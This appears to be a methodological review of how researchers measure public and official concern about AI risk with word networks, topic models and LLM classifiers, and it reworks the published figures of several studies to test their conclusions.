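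Crépel and Cardon labelled 2,000 headlines by hand, trained a classifier on them to find critical articles, and checked its results manually. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, and "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. They found 2,091 critical articles, or 7.1% of the corpus. The true share was probably higher, because the classifier judged only headlines and so missed alarming articles with neutral ones. Crépel and Cardon say that the collection is neither exhaustive nor representative.

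They then extracted 2,991 terms from the full text of the critical articles and linked terms that shared a sentence, which produced 54,062 links, or about 36 per term. They found 23 clusters using the Louvain algorithm, which moves terms between groups as long as this increases the number of links inside groups beyond the number expected by chance. They assigned each article to one cluster, and the five largest held about three quarters of the articles.

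| Cluster | Share of critical articles | Typical worry |
|---|---|---|
| Web algorithms | 22% | Facebook, YouTube and Google censor material or promote falsehoods |
| Future of AI | 18% | Machines surpass people or destroy them |
| Job automation | 14% | Robots and AI replace workers |
| Killer robots | 11% | Autonomous weapons cause a catastrophic war |
| Facial recognition | 10% | Governments and companies track people |

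The four topic-model studies of news described earlier reported no topic for extinction. This study has a cluster that includes it, partly because Crépel and Cardon first set aside the 93% of articles whose headlines were not critical. The cluster still contains only about 376 articles, which is 18% of the critical ones and 1.3% of everything the outlets published on AI and algorithms. Not all of these are about extinction. One typical headline, for example, is a prediction that AI will create a "useless class" of people.

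Words for remedies are spread across the map, with "ban" and "petition" on one side and the names of regulators and legislatures on the other, so regulation has no cluster of its own.

The two largest clusters kept a fairly stable share of the criticism over the five years. Critical articles about job automation, killer robots and self-driving cars peaked in 2017 and 2018 and fell in 2019, when those about facial recognition and deepfakes rose sharply. Crépel and Cardon found similar trends in non-critical articles about several of these technologies. Criticism of a technology therefore seems to have risen and fallen with general interest in it, so the decline in articles about job automation may not mean that people became less afraid for their jobs.

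#### Two vocabularies of criticism

The robot and algorithm sides of the map differ in more than the problems associated with each. Crépel and Cardon labelled about two thirds of the terms by hand, as technologies, groups of people, problems and so on, and compared the two sides.

| | Robots region | Algorithms region |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | robots, weapons, drones, superintelligence | search engines, facial recognition, chatbots |
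| Victims | humans, humankind, workers, soldiers | users, women, children, black defendants |
| Problems | human extinction, arms race, job losses | bias, privacy, surveillance, fake news |
| Typical verbs | destroy, enslave, replace | filter, censor, discriminate |
| Time | "the next 50 years", "this century" | "this week", "recent months" |

For verbs and expressions of time, they divided a term's relative frequency in one set of articles by its relative frequency in the other, then took the logarithm. If "destroy" makes up 4 of every 1,000 verbs in the robots articles and 1 of every 1,000 in the algorithms articles, the ratio is four to one.

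They call the language of the robots region "prophecy" and that of the algorithms region "critique". Writers in the robots region describe machines threatening humanity as a whole at some vague future date. Writers in the algorithms region describe named companies harming particular groups now, and call on particular institutions to stop them. Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom appear in the robots region, and Mark Zuckerberg and Donald Trump in the algorithms region.

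Several independent signs support the finding that journalists criticised AI in two different vocabularies, so it looks solid. It is much less clear which vocabulary accounted for more articles. Crépel and Cardon put the robots region at 53% of the articles, but Crépel later reported 52% for algorithms, which leaves only 48% for robots. The difference hardly matters, because they drew the dividing line to get two halves of comparable size, so neither figure is evidence that one kind of fear was more common.

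The robots region is also a poor measure of extinction fears, because it includes job automation and killer robots, which together have more articles than the cluster on the future of AI. Job losses can be as immediate and political as biased algorithms, and the word "prophecy" fits them poorly. Crépel and Cardon also note that a term linked to both sides tends to land in the middle of the map, where the dividing line can put it in an unexpected half.

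They interpret the fear of autonomous machines as a leftover from earlier waves of AI, with little connection to what deep learning could do. Companies now sell agents built on deep learning that carry out long tasks on their own, which weakens the idea that one of the vocabularies was about real technology and the other about fiction. This does not affect the map itself, which shows how journalists wrote between 2015 and 2019.

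Crépel later extended the work to French news from 2011 to 2020, comparing critical articles with those that promised benefits. The larger French network has 6,802 terms, but the articles behind it were selected less accurately. In a check on 200 articles, the classifier found 9 of the 16 that belonged to what appears to be the critical category and wrongly added 10 others. Sixteen is a small sample, but if about half the articles labelled critical are not critical, the network would blur the distinctions it is meant to show.

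### Whose names appear in the French debate

Tsimpoukis (2025), in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, studied France from 2012 to 2022, using 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. He grouped passages with the Reinert method, another technique based on co-occurrence. The software cuts the texts into short segments, splits the segments into two groups whose vocabularies differ as much as possible, and then keeps splitting the groups.

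Passages about risk became unusually common in the press in 2015. Tsimpoukis links this to an open letter on autonomous weapons (not the January 2015 letter on "robust and beneficial" AI) whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Coverage peaked in 2018, when President Macron announced a national AI strategy. Between 2016 and 2019, 23% of the press material was about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups, and another 18% was about the international economy and the big American and Chinese technology companies.

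Tsimpoukis also drew a network of the people and organisations that newspapers named together. Most of the names fell into four clusters: big technology companies, French and European politicians and institutions, car manufacturers, and the defence, aerospace and security industries. He concludes that industry and government monopolised the discussion as sources.

The network shows that newspapers mentioned these organisations, but not that they relied on them as sources. An article quoting Google's press office and one attacking Google for tracking its users both add to Google's links. In his own material from X, many of the posts in a group by critics of the technology industry concerned Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, after she had written about bias in large language models. Those posts would link "Google" to "ethics" as strongly as a company announcement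 of new ethical principles.

The choice of newspapers also favours companies, because half of the press articles came from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*. Tsimpoukis treats only one cluster as an exception to the dominance of industry and government. It contains the Communist Party, a trade union, the national ethics committee and the newspaper *L'Humanité*. *L'Humanité* is also one of the nine newspapers studied, so some mentions of it may be the paper printing its own name.

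His evidence that newspapers diverged after 2020 is stronger because it comes from their whole vocabulary. Left-wing and centrist papers wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while right-wing and business papers wrote more about innovation and the economy. Around the same time, France passed a security law that allowed police to film from drones, and several countries used biometric surveillance during the pandemic.

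Extinction hardly appears in his press results after 2015. On Facebook, a class of passages about the apocalypse made up 5% of the material from 2016 to 2019. In his example, AI taking control is listed with zombies, mutants and extraterrestrials, and the pages that posted such material were mostly about mysticism and literature. Anyone who measured concern about AI by counting posts that contain both "artificial intelligence" and "apocalypse" would include all of this.

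### What "safety" means in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses word networks to compare official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. All three governments write about "safety" and "risk", but Guo and Zhang argue that the EU regulates AI as a product that needs a certificate, the US as a system whose performance needs improving, and China as infrastructure that must remain politically stable. They call this difference "structural incommensurability" and say that technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

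Their software joined phrases such as "high risk" into single tokens and moved a 15-token window through the texts. It removed links with negative NPMI, but could keep links to a few protected terms, including "ai" and "safety", based on raw counts. Judging by the centrality scores, each network had 50 terms.

In the EU network, "high_risk" has the most links (18). The terms with the highest eigenvector centrality are "conformity_assessment", "notified_body" and "quality_management", which all belong to the procedure for certifying products. In the US network, "risk" has the most links (19), and "education", "employment" and "finance" have the highest eigenvector centrality. In the Chinese network, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, has the most links (14).

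Guo and Zhang then ranked the terms most closely associated with "safety" by NPMI. "Health" came first in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and *wending* (stability) in the Chinese ones. They take the American result as a sign that the US treats safety as an engineering property.

#### A top result that rests on one word

Guo and Zhang publish the number of windows for each pair, so anyone can rework the scores. In the US table, "safety" fills 280 windows, "robustness" fills 15, and 14 contain both. (The column headings are out of order, but a pair cannot share more windows than either term fills, so only one reading is possible.) With these numbers, the published NPMI of 0.383 implies about 2,012 windows in total:

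ln[ 14 × 2,012 ÷ (280 × 15) ] ÷ ln( 2,012 ÷ 14 ) = 1.90 ÷ 4.97 = 0.383

The same total reproduces the other scores in the table.

| Term | Windows with the term | Also containing "safety" | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robustness | 15 | 14 | 2 | 0.383 |
| reliability | 15 | 12 | 2 | 0.342 |
| product | 164 | 47 | 23 | 0.192 |
| harm | 657 | 147 | 91 | 0.182 |

If the window moves one token at a time, each mention of a word is counted in 15 successive windows. Guo and Zhang do not state the step size, but their frequencies fit this assumption exactly. "Employment" is used 16 times and appears in 240 windows, and "machine_learning" is used 8 times and appears in 120, which is 15 windows per use in both cases.

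The strongest American association with safety therefore seems to come from a single use of "robustness", and the second strongest from a single use of "reliability". The simplest explanation for the 14 shared windows is that "safety" was the next token after "robustness". "Reliability" would be three tokens away from "safety", so both results could come from the same list of desirable qualities. "Harm" shares more than ten times as many windows with "safety" as "robustness" does, but ranks lower.

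The EU texts, by contrast, use "robustness" 31 times, which is about eight times as often per window as the American texts. If frequent use of the word were a sign of an engineering view of safety, these figures would be evidence of that view in the EU texts rather than the American ones.

The figures also suggest that the window was far wider than Guo and Zhang intended. They chose 15 tokens to match the length of a complex policy clause. But a text with about 2,000 windows, each starting one token after the last, has only slightly more than 2,000 tokens, and the 49 American terms in their appendix account for 1,934 of them. No ordinary text consists almost entirely of words such as "risk", "privacy" and "oversight", so the software apparently deleted the other words before applying the window. If one word in ten remained, 15 tokens would cover about 150 words of the original, enough to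 link terms from different paragraphs.

*ConText*, a set of teaching slides on building networks from text (Diesner, 2015), explains that after removing words, software can either close the gaps, so that the words on either side become adjacent, or keep the original distances. In the passage about the minister, "rules" and "extinction" are nine words apart. Removing "had", "of" and "on", and joining "facial recognition" into one token, leaves them five apart. A window of eight tokens would therefore link the pair only if the software closed the gaps.

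#### Which of the three findings survive

The European result has a much firmer basis, since "health" appears in 975 windows and 715 of them contain "safety". But the AI Act repeatedly refers to risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", so the link may mostly reflect a stock legal phrase. This makes the score weak evidence of how officials think about AI. The result is still consistent with Guo and Zhang's claim that the product-safety tradition shaped the Act, because such phrases can come from product-safety law.

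Lower rows of the EU table show signs of faulty merging. "High_risk" appears twice, with 15 windows each, although the appendix lists 440 uses of the term. "Ai_systems" also has 15 windows, while "ai_system" has 1,207 uses. These rows are probably stray variants that the software failed to combine with the main term. Nine of the 20 rows have exactly 15 windows, so each seems to be based on a single mention.

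A simple remedy is to require a minimum number of mentions. The next table includes only terms that appear in at least 75 windows, so each term is mentioned at least five times.

| Texts | Closest to "safety" as published | Closest with at least five mentions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | health, security, trustworthy AI, AI systems, other non-personal data | health, security, fundamental rights, internal market, risk |
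| US | robustness, reliability, risk mitigation, auditor, freedom | product, harm, security, service, deployment |
| China | stability, evaluation, rights/interests, threateningness, principles | stability, evaluation, rights/interests, principles, potential |

The Chinese list barely changes. The European list loses its odd terms but keeps its top two. None of the American terms remain, and the new top term is "product", the idea that is supposed to distinguish the EU from the US. "Security" is now in both Western lists. Guo and Zhang's contrast between a European product and an American system therefore loses most of its support from the word associations, although this does not show that the two governments see AI in the same way.

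The scores for different jurisdictions are not comparable either. *Anquan* fills 37% of the Chinese windows, so a term with as many windows as "stability" could score at most 0.26, even if all of them contained *anquan*. "Stability" scores 0.24, which is close to that maximum. "Safety" is rarer in the American texts, where a term that fills 15 windows could reach 0.40. Because the scores depend on how common the words are, they do not show that China's link between security and stability is weaker than America's link between safety and robustness.

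#### Central terms that hardly anyone used

The centrality scores have similar problems. In the American texts, "finance" occurs 6 times and has an eigenvector centrality of 0.401, while "risk" occurs 152 times and scores 0.015. A few sentences listing the areas where automated decisions affect people's lives would produce the same scores, as in the nine-term example. Guo and Zhang instead take the high scores of "education", "employment" and "finance" to mean that American authority lies with regulators in each sector. They may be right, since American regulation does rely heavily on such agencies.

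In the American network, "risk" has 19 links, one more than "ai" and "right". The network also treats "ai" (18 links), "ai_system" (13) and "automated_system" (16) as separate terms, and merging them would probably put AI ahead of risk. A Chinese word that covers both safety and security has a similar advantage over the two English words, which split the links between them. The rule that protects "safety" from pruning also helps the Chinese word.

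Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a bridge between technical and political terms. The usual measure of bridging is betweenness centrality, which counts how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.05, compared with 0.30 for "R&D" and 0.29 for "algorithm", and 15 terms in the Chinese network score higher. Their description of the EU's certification procedure as a passage point has more support, since "conformity_assessment" has the highest betweenness and eigenvector centrality in the EU network and occurs 77 times.

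A central term in a word network may be one that people argue about constantly or one they attach to everything without much thought. This makes it difficult to interpret centrality as importance, including in networks drawn from testimony to the US Congress in 2023.

### How far small choices change a network

Merging problems like Guo and Zhang's are common in this kind of research. Diesner (2012), in the thesis *Uncovering and Managing the Impact of Methodological Choices*, tested the effect of having software first work out which expressions refer to the same thing, for example that "Sam Altman", "Altman" and "he" are one person. This step changed the identity or weight of 76% of the terms and 23% of the links, and the most central terms were completely different with and without it.

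Diesner also compared automatically built networks with ones that subject experts had helped to build, and found hardly any resemblance. Her thesis was mainly about people, organisations and resources, so the percentages may not apply to abstract words such as "safety". The percentages are directly relevant to networks of names such as Tsimpoukis's, in which "Macron", "the president" and "the Élysée" may or may not count as one actor. Diesner, Evans and Kim found in *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties* that mistakes in merging or splitting names alone can greatly change the results.

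More recent work shows that the warning also applies to networks of words. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) built networks from social media posts and records of academic publications, preparing the same data in different ways. The distribution of centrality, the ranking of terms and the clusters all depended on the preparation. It also notes that researchers often cannot share the original texts and publish only the finished network, so readers cannot test other choices. *Windows on Waverley*, a study of characters in novels, varied only the sliding window and still got different networks from the same books.

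Large patterns are probably more reliable than rankings. Changing the window might move "liability" from one cluster to another in Crépel and Cardon's map, but it would be unlikely to put "human extinction" beside "Facebook users". It could easily erase a difference of one link between two terms.

### Checks on a link

The easiest protection against rare words is a minimum count, which researchers should set in mentions rather than windows, because one mention appears in many overlapping windows. They should also publish how often each term occurs, as Guo and Zhang did. Readers needed those figures to see that Guo and Zhang's leading American result depended on so little text.

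Resampling shows how much a result depends on a few documents. The researcher randomly draws as many documents as the corpus contains, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the network from that sample, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. If a corpus has ten documents and only one contains "robustness", that document will be missing from about 35% of the samples (0.9 to the power of 10), and so will the link. The "health" link would very likely appear in most samples if several documents contained it. A researcher could then report that a term was among the five closest to "safety" in, say, 95% of the samples, which is more informative than a score to three decimal places.

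Researchers can just as easily rebuild the network with other windows and merging rules. Guo and Zhang's comparison would be more convincing if it held with sentences as windows, with "safety" and "security" merged in the English texts to match *anquan*, and with no protected terms.

These checks can't show what a link means. As with word counts, a warning about extinction, a denial and a joke each add one to the total, so someone has to read the sentences, which would have taken about a minute for "robustness" in the American policy texts. If "regulation" and "extinction" share 400 sentences, a researcher could read a random 100 and note who is speaking and whether that person accepts the danger. Suppose 45 call for rules because of the danger, 35 dismiss the danger as a distraction from other rules, and 20 mention both in passing. The link would then mostly reflect a dispute, and only about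 180 of the 400 sentences would express the fear that the network appears to show.

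## Sorting texts into risk categories with classifiers and language models

Topic models often don't produce a separate theme for extinction. A classifier uses categories the researcher chose in advance, so it counts extinction even if only 1% of articles mention it. As with a dictionary, the results depend on what the researcher includes. They also depend on how well the software applies each category, and the same program can be excellent at one category and poor at another.

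Many researchers take their list of categories from a taxonomy, a catalogue of risks sorted into groups and subgroups. The AI Risk Repository at MIT now divides its seven domains into 24 subdomains. An outside list makes studies easier to compare and stops researchers from shaping the categories to fit their results. But MIT's researchers built theirs to organise the expert literature, so the domains vary greatly in breadth. The domain "socioeconomic and environmental harm" covers job losses, the devaluing of human art, races between developers, the energy use of data centres and "governance failure" (rules too weak to manage AI), while extinction has no subdomain of its own.

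### From an article to a category

Recent studies that use language models mostly work like this:

1. **Filter.** The model reads each article and decides whether it describes any effect of AI.
2. **Extract.** It summarises each harm in a sentence. An op-ed might yield two, one about chatbots replacing paralegals and one about a superintelligence killing everyone.
3. **Assign.** It puts each summary into one category, using written definitions.
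4. **Compare.** People label a random sample of the same summaries, and the researcher compares the two sets of labels.
5. **Count.** The researcher adds up the categories, by harm or by article.

The second step lets an article count towards several concerns, which BERTopic normally does not allow. The language model works from definitions alone, an approach called zero-shot classification, so it needs no hand labels for training. The comparison in step 4 still requires them.

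### How errors change a ranking

Suppose people and software label the same 1,000 harms, and 50 of them really concern extinction.

| | People: extinction | People: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: extinction | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Software: something else | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the software's extinction labels that are right, here 45/60, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real cases it finds, 45/50, or 0.90. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.82. Studies with many categories often report the macro F1, the plain average of every category's F1 score.

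The software reports 60 cases when there are 50. In general, the reported count equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so a category's count is too high if recall is higher than precision and too low if recall is lower.

Rare categories are the most exposed, because even a low rate of false alarms among thousands of other texts can outnumber the real cases. Here is an invented corpus of 10,000 harms:

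| Category | True cases | Found | Wrongly added | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Surveillance | 500 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Extinction | 300 | 270 | 330 | 600 |

The software wrongly labels 5% of the other harms as job loss, but the job loss total is still correct because the software misses as many real cases as it adds. It wrongly labels only 3.4% of the other harms as extinction, but this doubles the size of that category and moves it above surveillance, even though the software is right 96% of the time about whether a harm concerns extinction. At the same error rate, it would report an extinction share of about 3.4% for a year in which nobody mentioned extinction.

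F1 does not show whether a classifier overcounts or undercounts a category. In this example, extinction has a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.90, so its F1 is 0.60. If the two figures were swapped, F1 would still be 0.60, but the software would report 150 cases instead of 600. Readers therefore need the precision and recall for each category to judge a ranking.

### Harms from AI in 27 countries

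In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) applied these steps to English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They began with links to 1.2 million articles, kept those from national outlets with a rating for political bias, and managed to download 42,853 articles, 43% of them American. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 47,731 harms in 16,312 of these articles.

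Two authors labelled 1,060 of the harms by hand. They started from a taxonomy based on eight government and sixteen company policies, but it had no category for extinction, environmental damage or the effects of AI governance. They added 16 categories for harms that did not fit, such as extinction, which would otherwise have been labelled "other".

Economic risks were the most common in the hand-labelled sample, at 13.2%, followed by deception and manipulation at 9.4%, privacy at 6.8%, AI governance at 6.1% and existential risks at 3.6% (38 harms). The economic category covers financial markets as well as jobs, so the sample does not show exactly how job loss compares with extinction. "AI governance" means harm that results from policies and regulations, so it reflects fear of bad regulation more than demand for rules.

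The two coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, which is very high agreement for a scheme with 31 categories. They revised the definitions together as they coded, which may have helped them agree.

GPT-4o then labelled the same 1,060 harms. The next table shows some of the broader groups the authors made by merging their categories. The GPT-4o counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

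| Category | Hand-coded | GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 299 | 355 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| No harm | 97 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AI governance | 65 | 76 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Usability | 46 | 32 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Existential | 38 | 48 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Ethical | 28 | 34 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Structure and power | 22 | 14 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

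GPT-4o was good at recognising extinction, probably because people write about it in distinctive terms. It was much worse at governance and ethics, which have vague boundaries. Allaham and colleagues point out that many of its mismatches were defensible, and that it chose an irrelevant category for only 155 of the 1,060 harms. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that a mismatch is not necessarily the software's mistake. But even a defensible mismatch moves a harm from one category's total to another's.

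GPT-4o's biggest failure was in identifying statements that describe no harm. The coders found 97 of these, and GPT-4o identified 5 of them. In the full corpus, it placed all but 384 of the 47,731 statements in a risk category. If the sample is representative, roughly 4,000 of the statements it placed in a risk category describe no harm.

The published prompt also mistakenly defines "existential_threats" as inequalities in access to AI, with a focus on fairness, accountability and transparency, which is almost word for word its definition of ethical risks. Either the published prompt is not the one that was used, or GPT-4o classified texts by the category's name instead of its definition. The high recall for extinction is compatible with both explanations. The near-identical definitions may have contributed to the poor score for ethical risks.

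#### Results for the full corpus

| Category | Share of all harms | Share of articles that report a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 31.1% | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 19.2% | 32.9% |
| System and operational | 14.2% | – |
| Cognitive | 7.0% | 14.2% |
| AI governance | 6.1% | – |
| Information | 5.2% | – |
| Content safety | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Existential | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.2% | 1.9% |

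The dashes mark categories that Allaham and colleagues left out of their main results because GPT-4o's recall was below 0.70. System and operational risks, the third-largest group, are therefore missing from the published ranking, and cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI rank third. Recall is a poor filter for this purpose because it keeps categories with many false positives, whose counts are too high, and removes categories that the model tends to undercount.

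The percentage for extinction also depends on what is being counted. Extinction makes up 3.5% of the harms, and it appears in 7.2% of the articles that report a harm and about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles about AI.

There is no overall figure for misuse because the taxonomy puts fraud under societal risks, cybercrime under legal risks, and terrorism and weapons under content safety. Anyone comparing misuse with extinction would have to regroup the original 31 categories.

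Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles that reported a harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Environmental risks were mentioned more often by left-leaning outlets (2.4%) than by right-leaning ones (0.7%). The most extreme result, 23.1% for existential risks in right-leaning outlets in Oceania, comes from very few articles, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

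### Nearly the same news, seven categories

In July 2025 the same three researchers published *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which covers the same period and much of the same press but sorts harms into the seven MIT domains. GPT-4o extracted 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles in six countries. The researchers checked its summaries for 50 articles and were satisfied with 48. They also labelled 300 harms by hand, and GPT-4o's macro F1 against those labels was 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the earlier study. Seven broad domains are easier to apply than the earlier study's 31 narrow categories, so the higher score does not mean the model had improved.

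| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% |

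Misuse ranks first in four of the six countries. Across all the articles, however, socioeconomic and environmental harm leads misuse by 36% to 33%, because nearly two thirds of the articles are American. In Britain, misuse leads by only 25 articles out of 2,114, and a small difference in accuracy between the two categories could reverse that lead.

None of the columns measures extinction or job loss. Extinction had its own category in the January study, but here it falls under the system safety domain, along with chatbots that give bad answers. The British and American shares for that domain, around a fifth, would therefore be badly misleading as estimates of extinction coverage.

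The comparison of American outlets shows that articles with the same risk label can raise very different concerns. On system safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, whereas left-leaning ones wrote about ChatGPT's weak guardrails. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning articles and 24.9% of left-leaning ones. Typical complaints on the right were that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives, so the higher percentage does not mean that the right worries more about racial bias. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on a wrongful arrest after a faulty facial recognition match.

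Two further details weaken the finding that the left worries most about socioeconomic harm and the right about misuse. On the left, socioeconomic harm leads misuse by only 36.7% to 36.2%, a difference of about five articles. On the right, misuse leads by much more (43.1% to 25.7%), but about 430 of the roughly 460 articles come from five websites. A quarter of the total is from NewsBusters, a conservative site devoted to criticising the media, which may explain why so many of the harms concern AI tools that favour left-wing news sources.

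The authors write that they gave GPT-4o the MIT subdomains, but the prompt in the appendix is the 32-category list from January, including the faulty definition of existential threats. They probably attached the wrong file. Until somebody publishes the right prompt, other researchers cannot repeat the classification exactly.

### "Threat" without a threat from AI

A good list of risk categories is little help if the texts being sorted are not about AI risk. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (September 2026), Yanhui Shen collected *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both an AI term and a risk word such as "threat", "fear" or "crisis". Of 387,051 articles, 7,787 qualified, and their share of the newspaper rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. The search did not require the two terms to be related, so an article could qualify without discussing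 AI risk.

Shen fitted a topic model with 18 topics and read the 20 most typical articles for each. Shen counted an article as relevant if its title named a harm from AI, or if at least one full paragraph explained how AI causes or worsens a harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, also classified the articles by this rule, and Shen settled the cases where the two disagreed.

Only 165 of the 360 articles (46%) passed. The pass rate ranged from 18 out of 20 for a topic about AI models and research to zero for one about analysts' forecasts. An article about Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard failed because it mentioned AI as background to an earlier Microsoft deal, and the threats it reported were part of a misconduct story. An article on the best ways to question ChatGPT passed, despite its title, because it explained how some prompts increase bias and errors.

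The 46% is not an estimate for the whole corpus, because Shen read equal numbers of articles from large and small topics and chose the most typical ones. But it is low enough to cast doubt on the 25-fold rise. If passing mentions of AI became more common as companies adopted it, part of the increase comes from articles that mention both AI and danger without connecting them.

Shen dropped the four topics with fewer than five relevant articles. This only partly solved the problem, because 122 of the 280 articles reviewed in the remaining 14 topics were also irrelevant. Shen then used embeddings to match each topic's 50 most probable words with the MIT definitions, and built a daily index for each domain that received any weight.

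Some of the matches are doubtful. A topic with the top words "student", "school", "fund" and "university" was assigned entirely to malicious actors and misuse, although only 5 of its 20 articles concerned AI risk. This is probably because MIT's definition of misuse mentions plagiarism in education. No topic was given any weight in system safety, the domain where extinction fits best, even though one of Shen's own examples of a relevant headline concerns a "Godfather of AI" who fears human extinction.

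The misinformation index matters most because it is the only one Shen found to be reliably priced. Buying the shares most sensitive to it and selling the least sensitive earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than standard models of share returns predict. But the index rests on a single topic whose top words include "trump", "president", "tiktok" and "election". Many of its largest peaks coincide with news about governance, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order and the Bletchley summit. Shen therefore interprets the index as a measure of how clear AI policy is. This interpretation fits the news much better than the "misinformation" label does, so the result is not proof that investors fear misinformation.

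### Abstract and tangible risks on one forum

Researchers have also used classifiers to track debate among people who regularly think about AI risk. One study covered 884 posts with the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" on LessWrong, an online forum that has discussed the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. The posts date from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

The researchers read the posts closely and identified two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts use reasoning about future machines that destroy humanity through their own actions. "Tangible" posts use evidence about existing systems and are mostly concerned with people who misuse them, for instance to write malware. This places misuse and extinction at opposite ends of a single scale.

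They wrote 32 example sentences for each category and used embeddings to measure how similar every post was to each sentence. A post's score for a category was a weighted average of its similarity to the closest example (70%) and its average similarity to all 32 (30%). Each post was assigned to the category with the higher score, and the difference between the two scores measured how far the post leaned towards tangible risk.

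The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it, so most posts were still abstract. For a stricter test, the researchers dropped posts with weak scores, leaving 55% of the posts, and compared the average lean before and after. It shifted by 0.044 on a scale from −1 to +1. Because the posts varied little, Cohen's d, which divides the shift by the typical spread, was 0.41. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the researchers' description of the effect as "medium-to-large" is somewhat too strong.

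For GPT-4, released in March 2023, d was 0.29, and the difference was no longer significant when only the posts with the strongest scores were kept. This is weak evidence of a second shift. Most posts from before GPT-4 also came before ChatGPT, so a single change in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, would also have produced a difference between posts from before and after GPT-4.

Three people labelled 40 posts to check the method. Any two of them agreed on about 80% of the posts, and the software matched their final consensus on 85%. With only 40 posts, the software's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. If its errors were equally common in both categories and both periods, they would have made the measured increase too small, and the real increase would be closer to 16 percentage points than the measured 11.

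A more serious problem, in the opposite direction, is that one of the example sentences for tangible risk describes tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. No post could mention ChatGPT before it existed, but afterwards even a post about extinction was likely to. Such a post would resemble the tangible examples more closely even if its author's fears had not changed. Removing product names from the posts and the examples and rerunning the comparison would test this. The forum probably did move towards tangible risks, but the size of the move is uncertain until someone runs that test.

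There is no sign in the data that the forum split into camps. When the researchers counted all posts, including those with weak scores, 94% of authors had written both kinds.

### When the prompt decides the conclusion

The LessWrong researchers tried a dictionary, which left 60% of the texts unclassified, and an older language model before settling on their method. As with sentiment tools, such choices can change the result. Baumann and colleagues call this danger "LLM hacking" (LLM stands for large language model). The term covers both picking a convenient set-up on purpose and getting a wrong answer by accident. Researchers may find a difference that does not exist, miss a real one, or get its direction wrong.

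*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used language models to label texts for social science tasks, then checked whether the statistical conclusions matched those from human labels. For 96.3% of the hypotheses, at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion. With only the best models, the figure was 66.5%, or 56.7% when at least two prompts had to give the wrong answer. At least one combination using a top model gave the right conclusion for 95.1% of hypotheses, so for many of them a researcher could have reported either the right or the wrong conclusion, depending on the model and prompt.

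These percentages measure how often someone looking for a wrong result could find one, so the rate for honest researchers must be lower. They are still a reason to be cautious about small differences, such as the one between right-leaning outlets (9.1%) and left-leaning outlets (6.8%) in coverage of existential risk. A researcher can settle on the prompt before seeing any results, publish it exactly as used, and report the results from several other prompts and models.

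### Correcting the counts

Researchers often report a classifier's accuracy and then analyse its labels as if they were perfect. Egami and colleagues showed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) how to use the hand-coded sample to correct the result as well. They call the method design-based supervised learning. For a text that nobody has read, it keeps the model's label. For a text in the hand-coded sample, it uses:

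corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ probability of selection

Suppose the model labels ten articles as being about extinction (1), but all ten are about something else (0), and a researcher reads one at random. The nine unread articles keep the value 1. The one the researcher read gets 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1, or −9. The ten values add up to 0, which is the correct total. An individual corrected label can be absurd, but the average is right in the long run, and a poor model only makes the estimate less precise.

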